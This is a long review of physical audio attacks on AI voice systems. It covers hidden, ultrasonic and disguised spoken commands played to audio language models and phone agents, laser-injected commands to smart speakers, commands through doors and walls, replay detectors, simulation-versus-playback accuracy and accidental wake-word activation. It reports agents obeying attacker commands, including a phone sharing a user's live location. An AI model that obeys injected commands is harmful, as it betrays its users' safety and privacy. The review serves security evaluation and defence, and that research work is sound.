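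Loudspeaker placement also mattered. On Qwen-Audio, at one metre, the attack worked at least once on every question when the two loudspeakers faced each other across the phone, but on only 70% of questions when both were on the same side, 60 degrees apart. Sounds not prepared for room acoustics never worked in this third-party test, consistent with the Chromebook result. An older jailbreak that relies on plain speech did about as well over the air as it had from a file. How much an attack loses in playback seems to depend heavily on whether it needs fine acoustic detail or just intelligible words.

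Chen, Song and colleagues also developed ways to hide an attack in music, sound effects or harmless speech, but they did not use them in the playback tests. In an online listening test of sounds made for users who attack a model themselves, people classed 83% of the undisguised sounds as harmful instructions and heard no instruction in 90% of those disguised as music or sound effects. The high success rates in playback therefore apply only to undisguised attacks, and the researchers did not test whether disguised ones also succeed when played through a loudspeaker.

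### Why a weak model can look safe

In *Piggybacking on Perception* (July 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues examined attacks that overlap with the user's speech. Most of their data come from audio files. They tested 11 models in a closed environment with simulated tools, using ten methods of disguising a spoken command. Another language model judged whether each agent had followed the attacker, which could introduce some errors.

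Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average attack success rate, 69.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, 27.0%. Flash-Lite might look like the safest choice, but it also failed most ordinary tasks. Liu and colleagues ran the users' requests without any attack, which makes the comparison possible:

| Model | User's task completed, no attack | Attack success rate | User's task completed under attack |
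|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.0% | 69.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.5% | 45.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 83.0% | 49.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.0% | 27.0% | 10.1% |

An agent that can't carry out a clear request to change the air conditioning will often fail to carry out a hidden one too. Dividing the attack success rate by the share of ordinary tasks completed roughly corrects for this. The result is 64% for Flash-Lite and 74% for Gemini 3 Pro, which removes most of the gap between them.

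There is stronger evidence that Qwen3-Omni-Flash really resists attacks. It completed as many ordinary tasks as Gemini 3 Pro but followed far fewer attacks, and the same correction gives 48%. This isn't conclusive, because the ordinary tasks used clear speech while the attacks used distorted or overlapping voices, and Qwen3-Omni-Flash may just be worse at understanding those. Testing it on harmless commands with the same distortion and overlap would show whether that explains the difference.

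The last column of the table shows how often the models completed the user's own request, which affects whether a user would notice an attack. Across all 11 models, completion fell from 76% without an attack to 25% with one. Someone who asks for the weather and gets no forecast has a reason to look at the screen, even if the attack was inaudible.

### Ultrasonic attacks and the missing microphone

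An ultrasonic method was the most successful of the ten in the sandbox, averaging 82%. This number needs special care because it comes from audio files, whereas an ultrasonic attack depends on a physical flaw in microphones.

People can't hear sound above about 20,000 hertz, but a microphone can still respond to it. A microphone's output is not perfectly proportional to the sound pressure that reaches it, and with some ultrasonic signals this distortion creates a copy of hidden speech at audible frequencies. The recording then contains speech that nobody in the room heard. Whether this happens, and how clear the speech is, depends on the individual microphone, its electronics, and the strength of the ultrasound when it arrives.

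A file test has no microphone to do this. A digital recording can also hold only frequencies up to half its sampling rate, and many audio language models take in 16,000 samples per second, which limits them to 8,000 hertz. The models must therefore have responded to sound that was already at ordinary frequencies in the files. The 82% is best read as the rate at which models obey once the hidden speech has reached them at that quality. If a phone produced a usable copy in 30% of attempts, for example, the attack would succeed about 25% of the time (0.82 × 0.30). If the phone's microphone filtered out the ultrasound before any distortion occurred, the rate would be close to zero, whatever the file score.

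In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested physical playback using sounds near the upper limit of hearing, which an ordinary loudspeaker can produce. They played 50 disguised harmful requests to a recording device, transcribed the recordings with a speech recogniser and passed the text to a language model. In the tests that varied the physical conditions, the model was Grok-4, which complied with 78% of the requests at one metre, 76% at four metres and 70% when the loudspeaker was at 90 degrees to the microphone. The difference between 78% and 70% is four of the 50 requests and could easily be due to chance.

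The recogniser got only 2% to 4% of words wrong when the researchers added office, street, park or restaurant noise, so the hidden speech arrived almost intact. Most of the remaining failures were presumably refusals by the model. Rates differed somewhat by device, at 78% on an iPhone 14 Pro and 68% on a Redmi Note 12. Ling and colleagues designed the sounds around microphone responses they had measured in advance, so these rates may not hold for a microphone that responds differently.

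A listening test also checked whether people could hear the attack. Thirty-two volunteers sat a metre from a loudspeaker and tried to tell background sound with a hidden request from the same background without one. They were right 47.5% to 52.5% of the time, depending on the background, and guessing would give 50%. The youngest volunteer was 21, so the test did not cover children and teenagers, who live in many homes and usually hear high frequencies better than adults do.

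### Changing the angle and distance

Liu and colleagues followed their sandbox tests with physical ones. They placed a loudspeaker half a metre from a device and moved it around the device in 15-degree steps, repeating each combination 20 times. The average attack success rate fell from 69% head-on to 28% at 90 degrees, though some combinations of model and method still worked about half the time from the side.

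This drop is much larger than the one in *Sirens' Whisper*, and differences in design could explain it. Ling and colleagues tested one method tuned to microphones they had measured. The average in *Piggybacking on Perception* covers ten methods, some of which depend on high frequencies. Loudspeakers emit high frequencies in a narrower beam than low ones, so these methods should lose more effectiveness when the loudspeaker no longer points straight at the microphone.

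The angle test is also limited because the loudspeaker played a single recording containing both the user's speech and the attack. Moving the loudspeaker therefore left the balance between the two voices roughly the same. In a real room, the user would not move with the attacker's loudspeaker, so the attack could become weaker relative to the user's voice as well as the room noise, and its success rate might fall faster.

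Two loudspeakers would avoid the problem. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) compares both arrangements for a different attack, in which someone tampers with a recogniser during training so that a certain sound makes it fail. The researchers played the speech and the trigger sound first from one loudspeaker and then from two, on opposite sides of the microphone and a metre away. The arrangement made little difference, with a word error rate of at least 80% either way. But a tampered model may be unusually sensitive to its trigger, so the result may not hold for hidden commands.

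Liu and colleagues report individual outcomes for longer distances. They tried a foreign-language command on three more models at two, three, four and five metres, and it worked in 10 of the 12 cases. On one model, the command failed at three metres but worked at four and five. Distance alone can't explain that pattern, and with one outcome per setting, chance is a likely reason. The researchers warn against treating these cases as a statistical description of long-range attacks.

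### A commercial phone and twenty volunteers

The most realistic part of *Piggybacking on Perception* used a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with an assistant that can operate apps. Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory, aged 20 to 40 and with normal hearing, asked the phone to check the weather and plan a route while an ultrasonic loudspeaker connected to laboratory equipment played the attack. The volunteers did not know when an attack would come or what form it would take. Each completed ten trials with each of three types of attack, for 600 judgments in total. The sessions took place indoors and outdoors.

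The phone carried out the attacker's command in about 60% of the inaudible attacks, and few volunteers noticed anything. Distorted speech was also effective, but volunteers often noticed the odd sound. When the attack used dialect or foreign speech, they tended to notice a voice without understanding it. Whether that counts as stealthy depends on the place, since an unfamiliar language would alarm people in an empty kitchen but not in a café.

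Liu and colleagues also detail one harmful outcome, in which a hidden command during a normal office conversation with the assistant made the phone share the user's live location and send the link to another phone. This is stronger evidence than a model only producing text, because a commercial product running its own software took a real action. However, it is a single demonstration, and the noise level is unclear because the paper describes the office as noisy in the text but quiet in the accompanying figure.

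### How the test conditions compare

Wang and colleagues note in their survey that the success of a physical attack depends heavily on how the sound is delivered and how the device is configured. The main playback tests differ on almost every such condition:

| Test | Distance | Room | Noise | Devices | Trials | User speaking? | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadasivan and colleagues, chosen text | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Chromebook to iPhone 15 | 10 random seeds per sound | No | Model's training only |
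| Chen, Song and colleagues, third-party attack | 1–3 m | One room, 10 × 4 × 3.5 m | Air conditioner, clock, voices, traffic | Two smart speakers to iPhone 15 Plus | 10 per question | Yes, just before the attack | Model's training only |
| Ling and colleagues, varied conditions | 1–4 m | Unknown | 36–38 dB, or 50 and 60 dB from a second loudspeaker | Loudspeaker to two phones and a separate microphone | 50 requests per setting | No | Model's training only |
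| Liu and colleagues, angle | 0.5 m | Laboratory | Unknown | One loudspeaker to a device microphone | 20 per combination | Yes, in the same recording as the attack | No added defence |
| Liu and colleagues, volunteers | Unknown | Indoors and outdoors | Varied | Ultrasonic loudspeaker to Doubao phone | 600, from 20 people | Yes, live | The phone's own |

Only the last test sent the sound through the complete software of a product. The tests in the table used smart speakers only to play the sound, so none of these results includes the effects of the echo cancellation and multiple microphones in a device such as the HomePod. No test in the table took place in a car, although *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) includes re-recordings from a parked SUV. Three of the studies also tested defences, but the attack rates given here are for tests without them.

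The table also includes no comparison between two ordinary rooms. Each laboratory result comes from one room, so readers cannot tell whether a rate of 70% would become 60% or 10% in another.

### What a small number of trials can show

Many physical tests have only 10 or 20 trials per setting. The 14% limit for an attack that fails in all 20 comes from a short calculation. If the true success rate is p, and each trial is independent, the chance of seeing 20 failures in a row is:

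(1 − p)²⁰

The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

At that rate, an attack that reached a device once a day would work about four times a month. More trials lower the limit, but slowly:

| Trials, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If an attack never succeeds in a large number of independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. If it always succeeds, the same reasoning gives a lower bound. Ten successes in ten independent playbacks are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. One success in one playback, as in the trials at two to five metres, is compatible with a rate as low as 5%.

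These limits assume that trials are independent, which is often untrue. The ten seeds in the Chromebook test do not count as ten playbacks, so even the 74% limit doesn't apply to them. The volunteer study has a milder version of the problem, because people with sharper hearing will tend to notice more attacks. If two judgments by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the 200 judgments on each type of attack would give about as much information as 70 independent ones.

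*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) is unusually careful about the limits of its data. One test used 20 prompts, each spoken by three people, and the researchers point out that the resulting 60 recordings are not 60 independent samples. They also found that their attacks worked less often when played over the air than when supplied as audio files, but they call that result a descriptive pilot because they lack complete trial counts.

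Even with independent trials, the limit covers only the placement tested. Twenty failures with the loudspeaker at 90 degrees can't rule out a high success rate from the front, where the average in *Piggybacking on Perception* was more than twice as high. A tester with time for only 20 playbacks could instead play the sound once from each of 20 randomly chosen placements. If all 20 failed, the limit would still be 14%, but it would apply to the average across the room.

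## How closely simulated results match physical ones

The best evidence on when a simulator can replace physical playback comes from running the same task both ways and comparing the results. The results match closely for ordinary speech, at least in the one office where researchers have checked carefully. The match is much worse for attacks and for detectors of replayed speech.

### Ordinary speech

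*FFASR* contains the most direct comparison for speech recognition. Saini and colleagues measured 44 room impulse responses in one office, covering six microphone positions and three acoustic treatments: bare brick, furniture and absorbing panels. They also simulated the same 44 responses and made 2,000 test clips from each set.

Across the 15 leading systems, the mean word error rate was 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones. For individual systems, the measured rate was between 2.5 points lower and 2.8 points higher than the simulated rate. Error rates ranged from 20% to 45% across these systems, so two systems ten points apart in one version would have kept their order in the other. For some of the weaker systems outside the top 15, the measured and simulated rates differed by up to 12.7 points.

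In Saini and colleagues' data, the 95% interval for the mean gap runs from 0.7 to 1.9 points. This suggests a small bias, with the simulated office slightly too easy, although they describe the gap as scatter around zero. The interval reflects only the variation between recognisers. They tested only one office, so how much the gap would vary between rooms is unknown.

An error of 1.3 points hardly matters when the average word error rate climbs from 4.4% close to the microphone to 41.3% in the low signal-to-noise condition. It matters more when estimating the effect of a moving talker, which raised the word error rate by only 1.3 to 2.7 points. A constant bias would cancel out when both conditions are simulated, but the benchmark has no physical measurements of the noisy rooms or moving talkers to test whether the bias is constant.

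The "measured" clips are partly simulated, because the test sentences were never played across the office. The comparison therefore checks how well the software models a room. It uses speech from 15 people reading sentences aloud, and does not include a smart speaker's front end, a closed commercial recogniser or an attack.

Seven of the eight authors work for Treble Technologies, which makes the simulation software behind the benchmark. The eighth works for Hugging Face, which hosts the leaderboard. Treble benefits if customers believe simulation can replace measurement, so an independent replication in other rooms would be valuable.

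The same company has published evidence that the choice of simulator matters a great deal. In *Room-acoustic simulations as an alternative to measurements for audio-algorithm evaluation*, Götz, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) used three simulators to recreate 72 impulse responses measured in two rooms. They then ran three audio algorithms on every measured and simulated version, two that remove reverberation and one that estimates how far away a talker is. The correlation between simulated and measured scores is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

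| Simulator | Correlation with measured results |
|---|---|
| Treble, wave-based | 0.73–0.92 |
| Treble, ray-based | 0.57–0.77 |
| Pyroomacoustics, ray tracing | 0.10–0.56 |

The comparison doesn't isolate the difference between wave-based and ray-based simulation, because the free Pyroomacoustics toolkit also used a cruder description of the loudspeaker and wall surfaces. The good scores came from detailed 3D models that included individual bricks, furniture, and absorbing panels that the researchers had tested in a laboratory. Many attack studies simulate far simpler, box-shaped rooms, and these results don't show that those simulations are accurate.

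### Detectors of replayed speech

Replay detection means deciding whether speech came from a live person or from a loudspeaker. Replayed speech has made a longer journey. In the notation of the standard room model, the two cases are:

live: y = h * x + n

replayed: y = h₂ * L(h₁ * x + n₁) + n₂

Here h₁ is the path from the talker to the attacker's hidden recorder, h₂ is the path from the attacker's loudspeaker to the device, and n₁ and n₂ are the noise at each stage. L is the combined effect of the attacker's equipment on the sound. A detector has to find traces of the extra recording and playback steps.

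ASVspoof is a series of public competitions for such detectors. The organisers used real replays in 2017 but switched to simulated ones in 2019. The database paper, *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), explains that they wanted a large collection in which they could control every factor. They calculated the room responses with the mirror-image method and imitated loudspeaker distortion with a mathematical model. Three room sizes, three ranges of reverberation time and three talker distances gave 27 acoustic settings. In each setting they simulated nine kinds of attack, which varied in the attacker's distance from the talker and the quality of the loudspeaker. The simulation had no background noise, so n₁ and n₂ were zero.

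*ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports how the same detectors did on simulated and real replays. The competition's organisers hid the real replays in the test data without telling competitors. This hidden set had 540 genuine recordings and 2,160 replays from three rooms. The paper uses the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where the share of genuine speech a detector rejects equals the share of replays it accepts. Guessing gives 50%.

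| Detector | Simulated replays | Real replays |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team, combined system | 0.39% | 30.74% |
| Winning team, single system | 0.52% | 19.68% |
| Fourth-placed single system | 1.29% | 41.11% |
| Organisers' first baseline | 11.04% | 12.73% |
| Organisers' second baseline | 13.54% | 29.44% |

The first baseline was about 28 times worse than the winning system in simulation, but it did best of all the reported detectors on real replays. The simulated results would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a product.

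Nautsch and colleagues think that the detectors had either overfit the simulated data or couldn't cope with noise. Simulated and physical results agreed better in quieter rooms, which supports the noise explanation. In the simulated data, detectors also did better as reverberation increased, because replayed speech picks up reverberation twice. This double reverberation is easy to detect without background noise, but real noise may mask it.

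The 2021 competition tested detectors only on real sound, but the only training data was the simulated speech from 2019. The organisers recorded in nine rooms, with three types of microphone at six positions between half a metre and two metres away. *ASVspoof 2021* (Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports an equal error rate of 24.25% for the best detector and 38% to 49% for the four baselines. At the best detector's rate, a household that gives 50 commands a day would have about 12 of them rejected, and about one in four replays would still be accepted.

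The rise from 0.39% to 24.25% doesn't measure the effect of simulation alone, because different teams entered different detectors. The "live" speech of 2021 also came from a high-quality loudspeaker, so the detectors were separating speech that had been played once from speech that had been played twice. The hidden test of 2019 gives a cleaner comparison because it scored the same detectors twice.

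The organisers then tried the reverse comparison, described in the competition's longer report, *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They simulated part of the 2021 test using impulse responses and background noise recorded in the same rooms with the same microphones. This time the simulation was the harder test. Four of the ten best detectors scored above 0.99 on a scale where 1 means the detector gives no protection. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the simulation had lost traces of real recording and playback that the detectors relied on. They warn against estimating real performance from simulated test data that doesn't faithfully reproduce the rooms and devices.

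So simulation made detectors look far too good in 2019 and too bad in 2021. No fixed correction could repair both results.

Adding noise to the simulation doesn't solve the problem either. Neri and Virtanen (2025), in *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection*, trained detectors for devices with two to seven microphones entirely on simulated speech with background noise. On new simulated speech, equal error rates were 8% to 14%. On real recordings, they were 19% to 55% in a noisy room, 47% to 62% in a quiet room and 42% to 57% in a moving vehicle. A rate above 50% is worse than guessing. The vehicle result isn't surprising, because every simulated room was at least three metres long, wide and high, but the quiet-room result is harder to explain.

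### Attacks as files and through the air

For attacks, direct comparisons are rarer and smaller. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, the study of recognisers that someone has tampered with during training, includes one of the most useful, because the researchers put an untampered recogniser through the same steps. They played 204 speech samples from an iPad Pro to a MacBook Pro one metre away, with and without the sound that sets off the hidden fault. These are the word error rates:

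| Test | Untampered recogniser | Tampered recogniser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only, as a file | 11.2% | 11.5% | 0.2 points |
| Speech only, played | 15.3% | 16.6% | 1.3 points |
| With trigger, as a file | 13.8% | 99.9% | 86.1 points |
| With trigger, one loudspeaker | 25.1% | 80.7% | 55.6 points |
| With trigger, two loudspeakers | 24.8% | 82.7% | 57.9 points |

Playing the speech and the trigger aloud removed about a third of the attack's effect, which was 86 percentage points from a file and about 56 to 58 over the air. These figures subtract the untampered recogniser's mistakes from the tampered recogniser's results. Without that subtraction, the drop looks smaller, from 99.9% to just over 80%, because the untampered recogniser also made more mistakes when the audio was played aloud.

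That estimate has weaknesses. The researchers matched the loudness of the trigger and the speech for playback but set an overall energy ratio for the files, so the trigger's level relative to the speech may have changed along with the path. Playback reached about 80 dB, much louder than normal conversation. Of the nine tasks on which they tested the attack, they tried only transcription over the air. The file version included no simulated room, so the comparison can't show whether a simulator would have predicted the loss.

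*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) tested sounds designed to make a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence. The sounds were tested in simulated rooms and then in a small, fairly quiet office, with the loudspeaker half a metre to three metres from the microphone. They had only minimal success in the office, and the researchers suspected that the simulation wasn't close enough to reality.

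The attack on the tampered recogniser only had to make it fail, while the sounds in the office had to produce particular words. That may be why the first attack lost so much less of its effect in real playback. Protopopov's attack fits this pattern, since it also had to produce a particular sentence and did worse in real playback than in simulation. But these studies used different recognisers, rooms and equipment, so the pattern is only suggestive.

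### Why speech may transfer when attacks do not

These studies measured the gaps above, but the explanations for those gaps are mostly inferences, because none of the studies varied the parts of the playback chain one at a time.

One likely reason is averaging. A word error rate pools thousands of words. If a simulator makes some words slightly too easy and others slightly too hard, many of the errors cancel. An attack may depend on every word of a single command. Suppose that a simulated room lets each word through 97% of the time and the real room 94%, and that a command has ten words. If the words are independent, the chance that the whole command arrives intact is:

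simulated: 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%

real: 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 54%

A three-point difference in word error rate has become a 20-point difference in attack success rate. A hidden signal may be even more fragile, because it often only just manages to change the model's output. The 12.7-point gap in *FFASR* indirectly supports this, since small differences between measured and simulated responses led to large differences in weak recognisers' errors, even with ordinary speech.

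Tuning to the simulator could also matter. Ordinary speech isn't designed to suit a simulator, but researchers often prepare attacks and train detectors on simulated sound, and either can end up relying on quirks that real rooms don't share. The 2019 competition fits this explanation, since the detectors that did best in simulation had the largest drop in performance outside it. The evidence on attacks is less clear. Schönherr and colleagues saw no clear benefit from tailoring the simulation to the real room, so a rough simulator may be good enough to prepare an attack but not to predict how often it will work.

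Loudspeakers are a third possible source of mismatch, because the standard room model treats them as linear. Roebben and colleagues found an error of around 4% of the signal's energy, which a recogniser can usually tolerate in ordinary speech. But that error would be about 40 times stronger than the alterations in AudioHijack, so a linear simulation can't show whether such an attack would still work when played through a loudspeaker. Inaccurate simulation of loudspeaker distortion also affects tests of replay detectors, because the distortion is one of the cues they use.

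Some evidence suggests that room acoustics explain only part of the gap. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested detectors of synthetic speech and found that their equal error rate rose from 4.7% to 18.2% when the speech had been played and re-recorded. Retraining the detectors with impulse responses from the same collection of replays lowered the rate on replays to 11.1%, recovering about half of the loss. The rest could come from distortion, noise or a detector that didn't learn everything it could have.

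Neri and Virtanen assumed that their microphones picked up all frequencies and directions equally, which real microphones do only approximately. Götz and colleagues ran their wave-based simulations only up to 7,000 hertz to save computation. That is high enough for most speech but too low to simulate attacks near or above the limit of hearing.

The manufacturer's own front end is the least understood part, because manufacturers rarely publish enough detail for anyone to reproduce it. None of the comparisons in this section included the complete front end of a commercial product, so nobody knows whether it would widen or narrow the gap between simulated and physical results.

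### What each method is fit for

Simulation is good enough to rank speech recognisers on ordinary speech if the simulator is detailed and the systems differ by more than a few points. It shouldn't be the only basis for ranking replay detectors, because simulation in the 2019 competition ranked them in the wrong order. Nobody has shown whether simulation ranks attacks or defences correctly.

Simulation is also the practical way to test many conditions, as *Room for Error* did. It can show which distances, angles and noise levels are worth testing physically. Testers should physically test some of the settings where the simulator predicts an attack will fail, as well as those where it predicts success. Otherwise they will miss attacks that the simulator wrongly rules out.

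Playing an attack aloud in a laboratory can show that it is physically possible. Using clean speech as a control can also show how much of the damage comes from the attack itself. The measured rates apply to the room and equipment used. To estimate how often an attack would work in people's homes, testers need to play it to the actual product in a sample of homes and positions that resembles real use.

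Simulation can make expensive physical trials go further, but only if it predicts individual outcomes. Suppose an attack succeeds in 60% of 10,000 simulated placements, and testers physically recreate 50 of them, chosen at random. The simulator predicts that the attack will succeed in 30 of the 50. In the physical tests, it succeeds in 25 of those 30 and fails in the other 20. The simulator therefore overestimated the success rate by 10 percentage points on this sample, which gives a corrected estimate of 50%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The 50 physical tests alone would give a margin of about 14 points.

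If only 15 of the 30 predicted successes had occurred, the corrected estimate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. That margin is no narrower than the playbacks alone would give, so the 10,000 simulated trials would not have made the estimate more precise.

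## Assistants in homes: attack tests and accidental activation

A home smart speaker has a wake-word detector, its maker's own front end and often a link to locks, alarms or a shopping account. Most laboratory playback tests leave these out. Between 2019 and 2023, several teams tried to send commands to home assistants using disguised speech, laser light and plain speech through closed doors, or to use music to keep one from waking. Two other teams counted how often television and other recorded speech woke the devices by accident.

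### Disguised commands on different hardware

Early disguised commands often worked only on the recogniser and loudspeaker they were made for. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) tried to remove that limit in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*. They distorted short spoken commands until they sounded like noise, then played them from a loudspeaker on a conference table to a microphone about 30 centimetres away. They gave the resulting recordings to seven speech recognisers as files.

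A trial counted as a success only if the recogniser transcribed every word correctly. Five commercial recognisers each received four commands and together transcribed 16 of the 20 correctly. Google's and Bing's got all four right, and Wit.ai's got two. Of the two open-source recognisers, one got 15 out of 15. The other failed on every command at first, then got four out of four when the researchers used less distorted versions. The team repeated the Google test with a different loudspeaker, a phone as the microphone and a noise generator running.

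These results show that a distorted command can still be recognized after ordinary equipment plays it over a short distance. The team tested no smart speakers and left out wake words, so the results don't establish that such a command would control a home assistant. They also didn't test whether people could understand the commands, arguing from published research on hearing that a small listening study would add little. The claim that a bystander would hear only noise therefore has no direct evidence.

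### Music that stops an Echo from waking

Li, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Music*, did test a product, with a more modest goal. They wanted to stop an Amazon Echo from hearing its wake word. In a home, a laptop played specially prepared guitar-like music 1.4 to 2.3 metres from the Echo, while two people took turns saying the wake word from 1.3 to 3.1 metres away. Their voices averaged 70 dB. Adding up the results for all positions gives:

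| Loudness of the music | Times the Echo woke |
|---|---|
| 70 dB | 20 of 270 (7%) |
| 60 dB | 27 of 270 (10%) |
| 50 dB | 62 of 270 (23%) |
| 40 dB | 107 of 270 (40%) |

With the study's laptop at its furthest position and playing at 70 dB, the Echo woke 14 times out of 90 during the prepared music, and 264 times out of 270 during ordinary guitar music, random tunes and random notes at the same level. Loudness alone therefore can't explain the difference.

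The result at 40 dB is harder to believe. If both levels refer to the same position, the music had a thousandth of the energy of the voice, yet the Echo missed 60% of the wake words. Li and colleagues don't say where they held the sound meter, so the ratio of voice to music at the device is unknown.

The music also had to be playing before the wake word. When it started a second afterward, the Echo woke every time. The attack can only stop the device from responding, which a user would soon notice. It would matter most to someone who relies on a voice assistant to call for help.

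### Light aimed at a microphone

Many small microphones respond to changes in the brightness of light as if they were changes in air pressure. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) used this effect to send voice commands by laser to 17 devices. The devices included smart speakers, phones, a tablet, a security camera and a thermostat, and ran assistants from Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook. A device counted as vulnerable at a given distance only if it recognised every command in the test set three times in a row.

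All 17 devices responded at close range. With the stronger of two beams, 11 still responded at 50 metres, the full length of the corridor. The phones stopped responding beyond 5 to 10 metres. With the weaker beam, two smart speakers responded at 110 metres, the longest distance available in that test.

The attack's success rate could drop sharply over a few metres. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres. Testing at only one distance could therefore have made the attack look almost perfect or the device look safe.

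In the most realistic trial, the researchers aimed a laser from a bell tower at a Google Home on a fourth-floor window sill 75 metres away, and the command got through a closed double-glazed window. Reverberation and distance, which weaken most sound-based attacks, had no effect because light carried the command. However, the attacker needs careful aim and a clear view of the microphone, so closing the blinds or moving the speaker away from the window would stop the attack.

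The study's findings about permissions apply whether a command arrives as light or sound. Google Home and Alexa speakers refused purchases from voices they did not recognise but let those voices unlock doors. Some locks required a spoken PIN, while garage-door openers often required nothing. Alexa checked PINs itself and stopped accepting guesses after three wrong attempts. Google left the check to the makers of connected devices, and one popular smart lock allowed unlimited guesses.

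Sugawara and colleagues reported the problem to the companies involved, including a microphone supplier, and agreed with them on a publication date in November 2019. A maker could shield the microphone from light, or check that all of a device's microphones picked up the same signal, which the tested devices evidently did not require. Neither change would stop a stranger's voice from unlocking a door, so that problem needs a separate fix.

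### Plain speech through doors, windows and walls

In *BarrierBypass*, Walker, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how voice assistants respond to a clear command played from outside the room. They played recordings of six human and six synthetic voices to a second-generation Amazon Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini through an ordinary interior door, a double-glazed window and a section of interior wall built into a soundproofed box. The command was a single word that would switch off an alarm. They ran 7,200 trials, with ten attempts per setting.

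The abstract highlights success rates of 100%, which come from the best of the 12 voices. Averaging over all 12 gives a different picture. These are the rates at which the devices recognised the command at the highest volume, 85 dB:

| Barrier | Echo Dot, average | Echo Dot, best voice | Home Mini, average | Home Mini, best voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, device 0.1 m away | 86% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
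| Door, device 2 m away | 36% | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Door, device 4 m away | 14% | 80% | 11% | 80% |
| Window, device 0.1 m away | 15% | 90% | 17% | 100% |
| Insulated wall section | 18% | 100% | 40% | 100% |

With the Home Mini two metres behind the door, recordings of human voices succeeded in 10 of 60 attempts, and all ten used the same person's voice. An attacker who tested voices at home on the same model of speaker could pick the best one and would do much better than the average suggests. A passer-by shouting through the letterbox would probably do worse than the best voice.

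The building itself explains much of the pattern. *BarrierBypass* gives typical ratings for how much sound each barrier blocks, about 20 dB for the door and 33 dB for the window. A command at 85 dB outside the door would therefore reach the other side at about:

85 − 20 = 65 dB

That is close to the level of normal conversation. Through the window, the same command would arrive at about 52 dB. A command spoken at 65 dB outside the door would arrive at 45 dB, about as loud as background noise in many rooms. No command at that volume got through any of the barriers. The gap under a door probably also helps sound get through. At the window, every attempt failed once the device was moved from 10 to 50 centimetres away, whereas the laser had worked through double glazing from 75 metres.

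All the trials took place in quiet rooms. A running dishwasher or a television near the device could lower these rates considerably. The tests also covered only one short word, and the researchers expect longer commands to be harder to recognize.

The team found that both speakers still accepted commands from unfamiliar voices, as Sugawara and colleagues had found about three years earlier. The manufacturers could have added checks for particular locks or alarms since then, but both of these widely sold speakers would still act on a stranger's voice from behind a door.

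### Why plain speech may be the greater threat

An intruder can use a loud, clear voice to command a home assistant, because the device is designed to pick out speech from across a room and this helps an intruder as much as the owner. Researchers have also developed commands that people can't hear or understand, but these often lose the detail they depend on over that distance.

Some direct evidence supports this difference. Li and colleagues tried disguised commands from several earlier studies on Alexa and Siri, and none of them worked. Walker and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey led by Abdullah, the first author of the 2019 study. The survey concluded that many hidden commands would fail in real settings because they are unreliable and don't transfer between systems. In the playback tests on audio language models, ordinary speech lost little of its effectiveness when researchers played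 it aloud, while noises that hadn't been prepared for playback stopped working.

Attacks that use plain speech will probably keep working after manufacturers update their products. An update may accidentally break a disguised command, but better recognition of distant, noisy speech would help a stranger behind the door as much as the owner inside.

People can hear the command, which is a drawback for the attacker only if somebody is listening. *BarrierBypass* assumes that the residents are out, asleep or in another room. Secrecy matters much more in an occupied home, so the inaudible attack on the Doubao phone, which succeeded about 60% of the time, is a more relevant comparison there. Which threat is greater therefore depends on who is at home and what the assistant may do without confirmation.

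### Accidental activation by television

Two studies from 2020 measured accidental activations. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television from 12 series, with more than a million words of dialogue. They tested four Echo Dots, a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod and a Harman Kardon Invoke, which ran Microsoft's Cortana. They played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain, for 536 hours in total, though the British tests did not include the Invoke. They used a camera to detect the lights that show a device is listening, and also checked network traffic and, where available, the companies' logs.

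In the American tests, the Invoke had 54 different accidental activations, an Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" had 53 and the HomePod had 51. The Invoke's total is one for every two and a half hours of programming. The rate in the paper's abstract, 0.95 an hour, is for only the worst combination of device and series. Some press coverage, such as TechRadar's *Your smart speaker could be listening in on your conversations by accident*, reported up to 19 accidental activations a day. That figure came from preliminary results, which have since been replaced by an improved analysis, according to the team's project page.

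Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers, with seven of the speakers set to American English. In a soundproof chamber, a loudspeaker about a metre away played 13 days of English audio twice, including television series, news, people reading aloud and recordings of dinner parties. Whenever a device lit up, the team replayed the passage ten times to confirm the activation, and two reviewers discarded cases in which someone had said the wake word or a related word.

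The number of confirmed accidental activations varied enormously between wake words:

| Wake word | Accidental activations in 312 hours of audio |
|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 |
| Alexa | 100 |
| Computer (Amazon) | 80 |
| Amazon | 67 |
| Echo (Amazon) | 43 |
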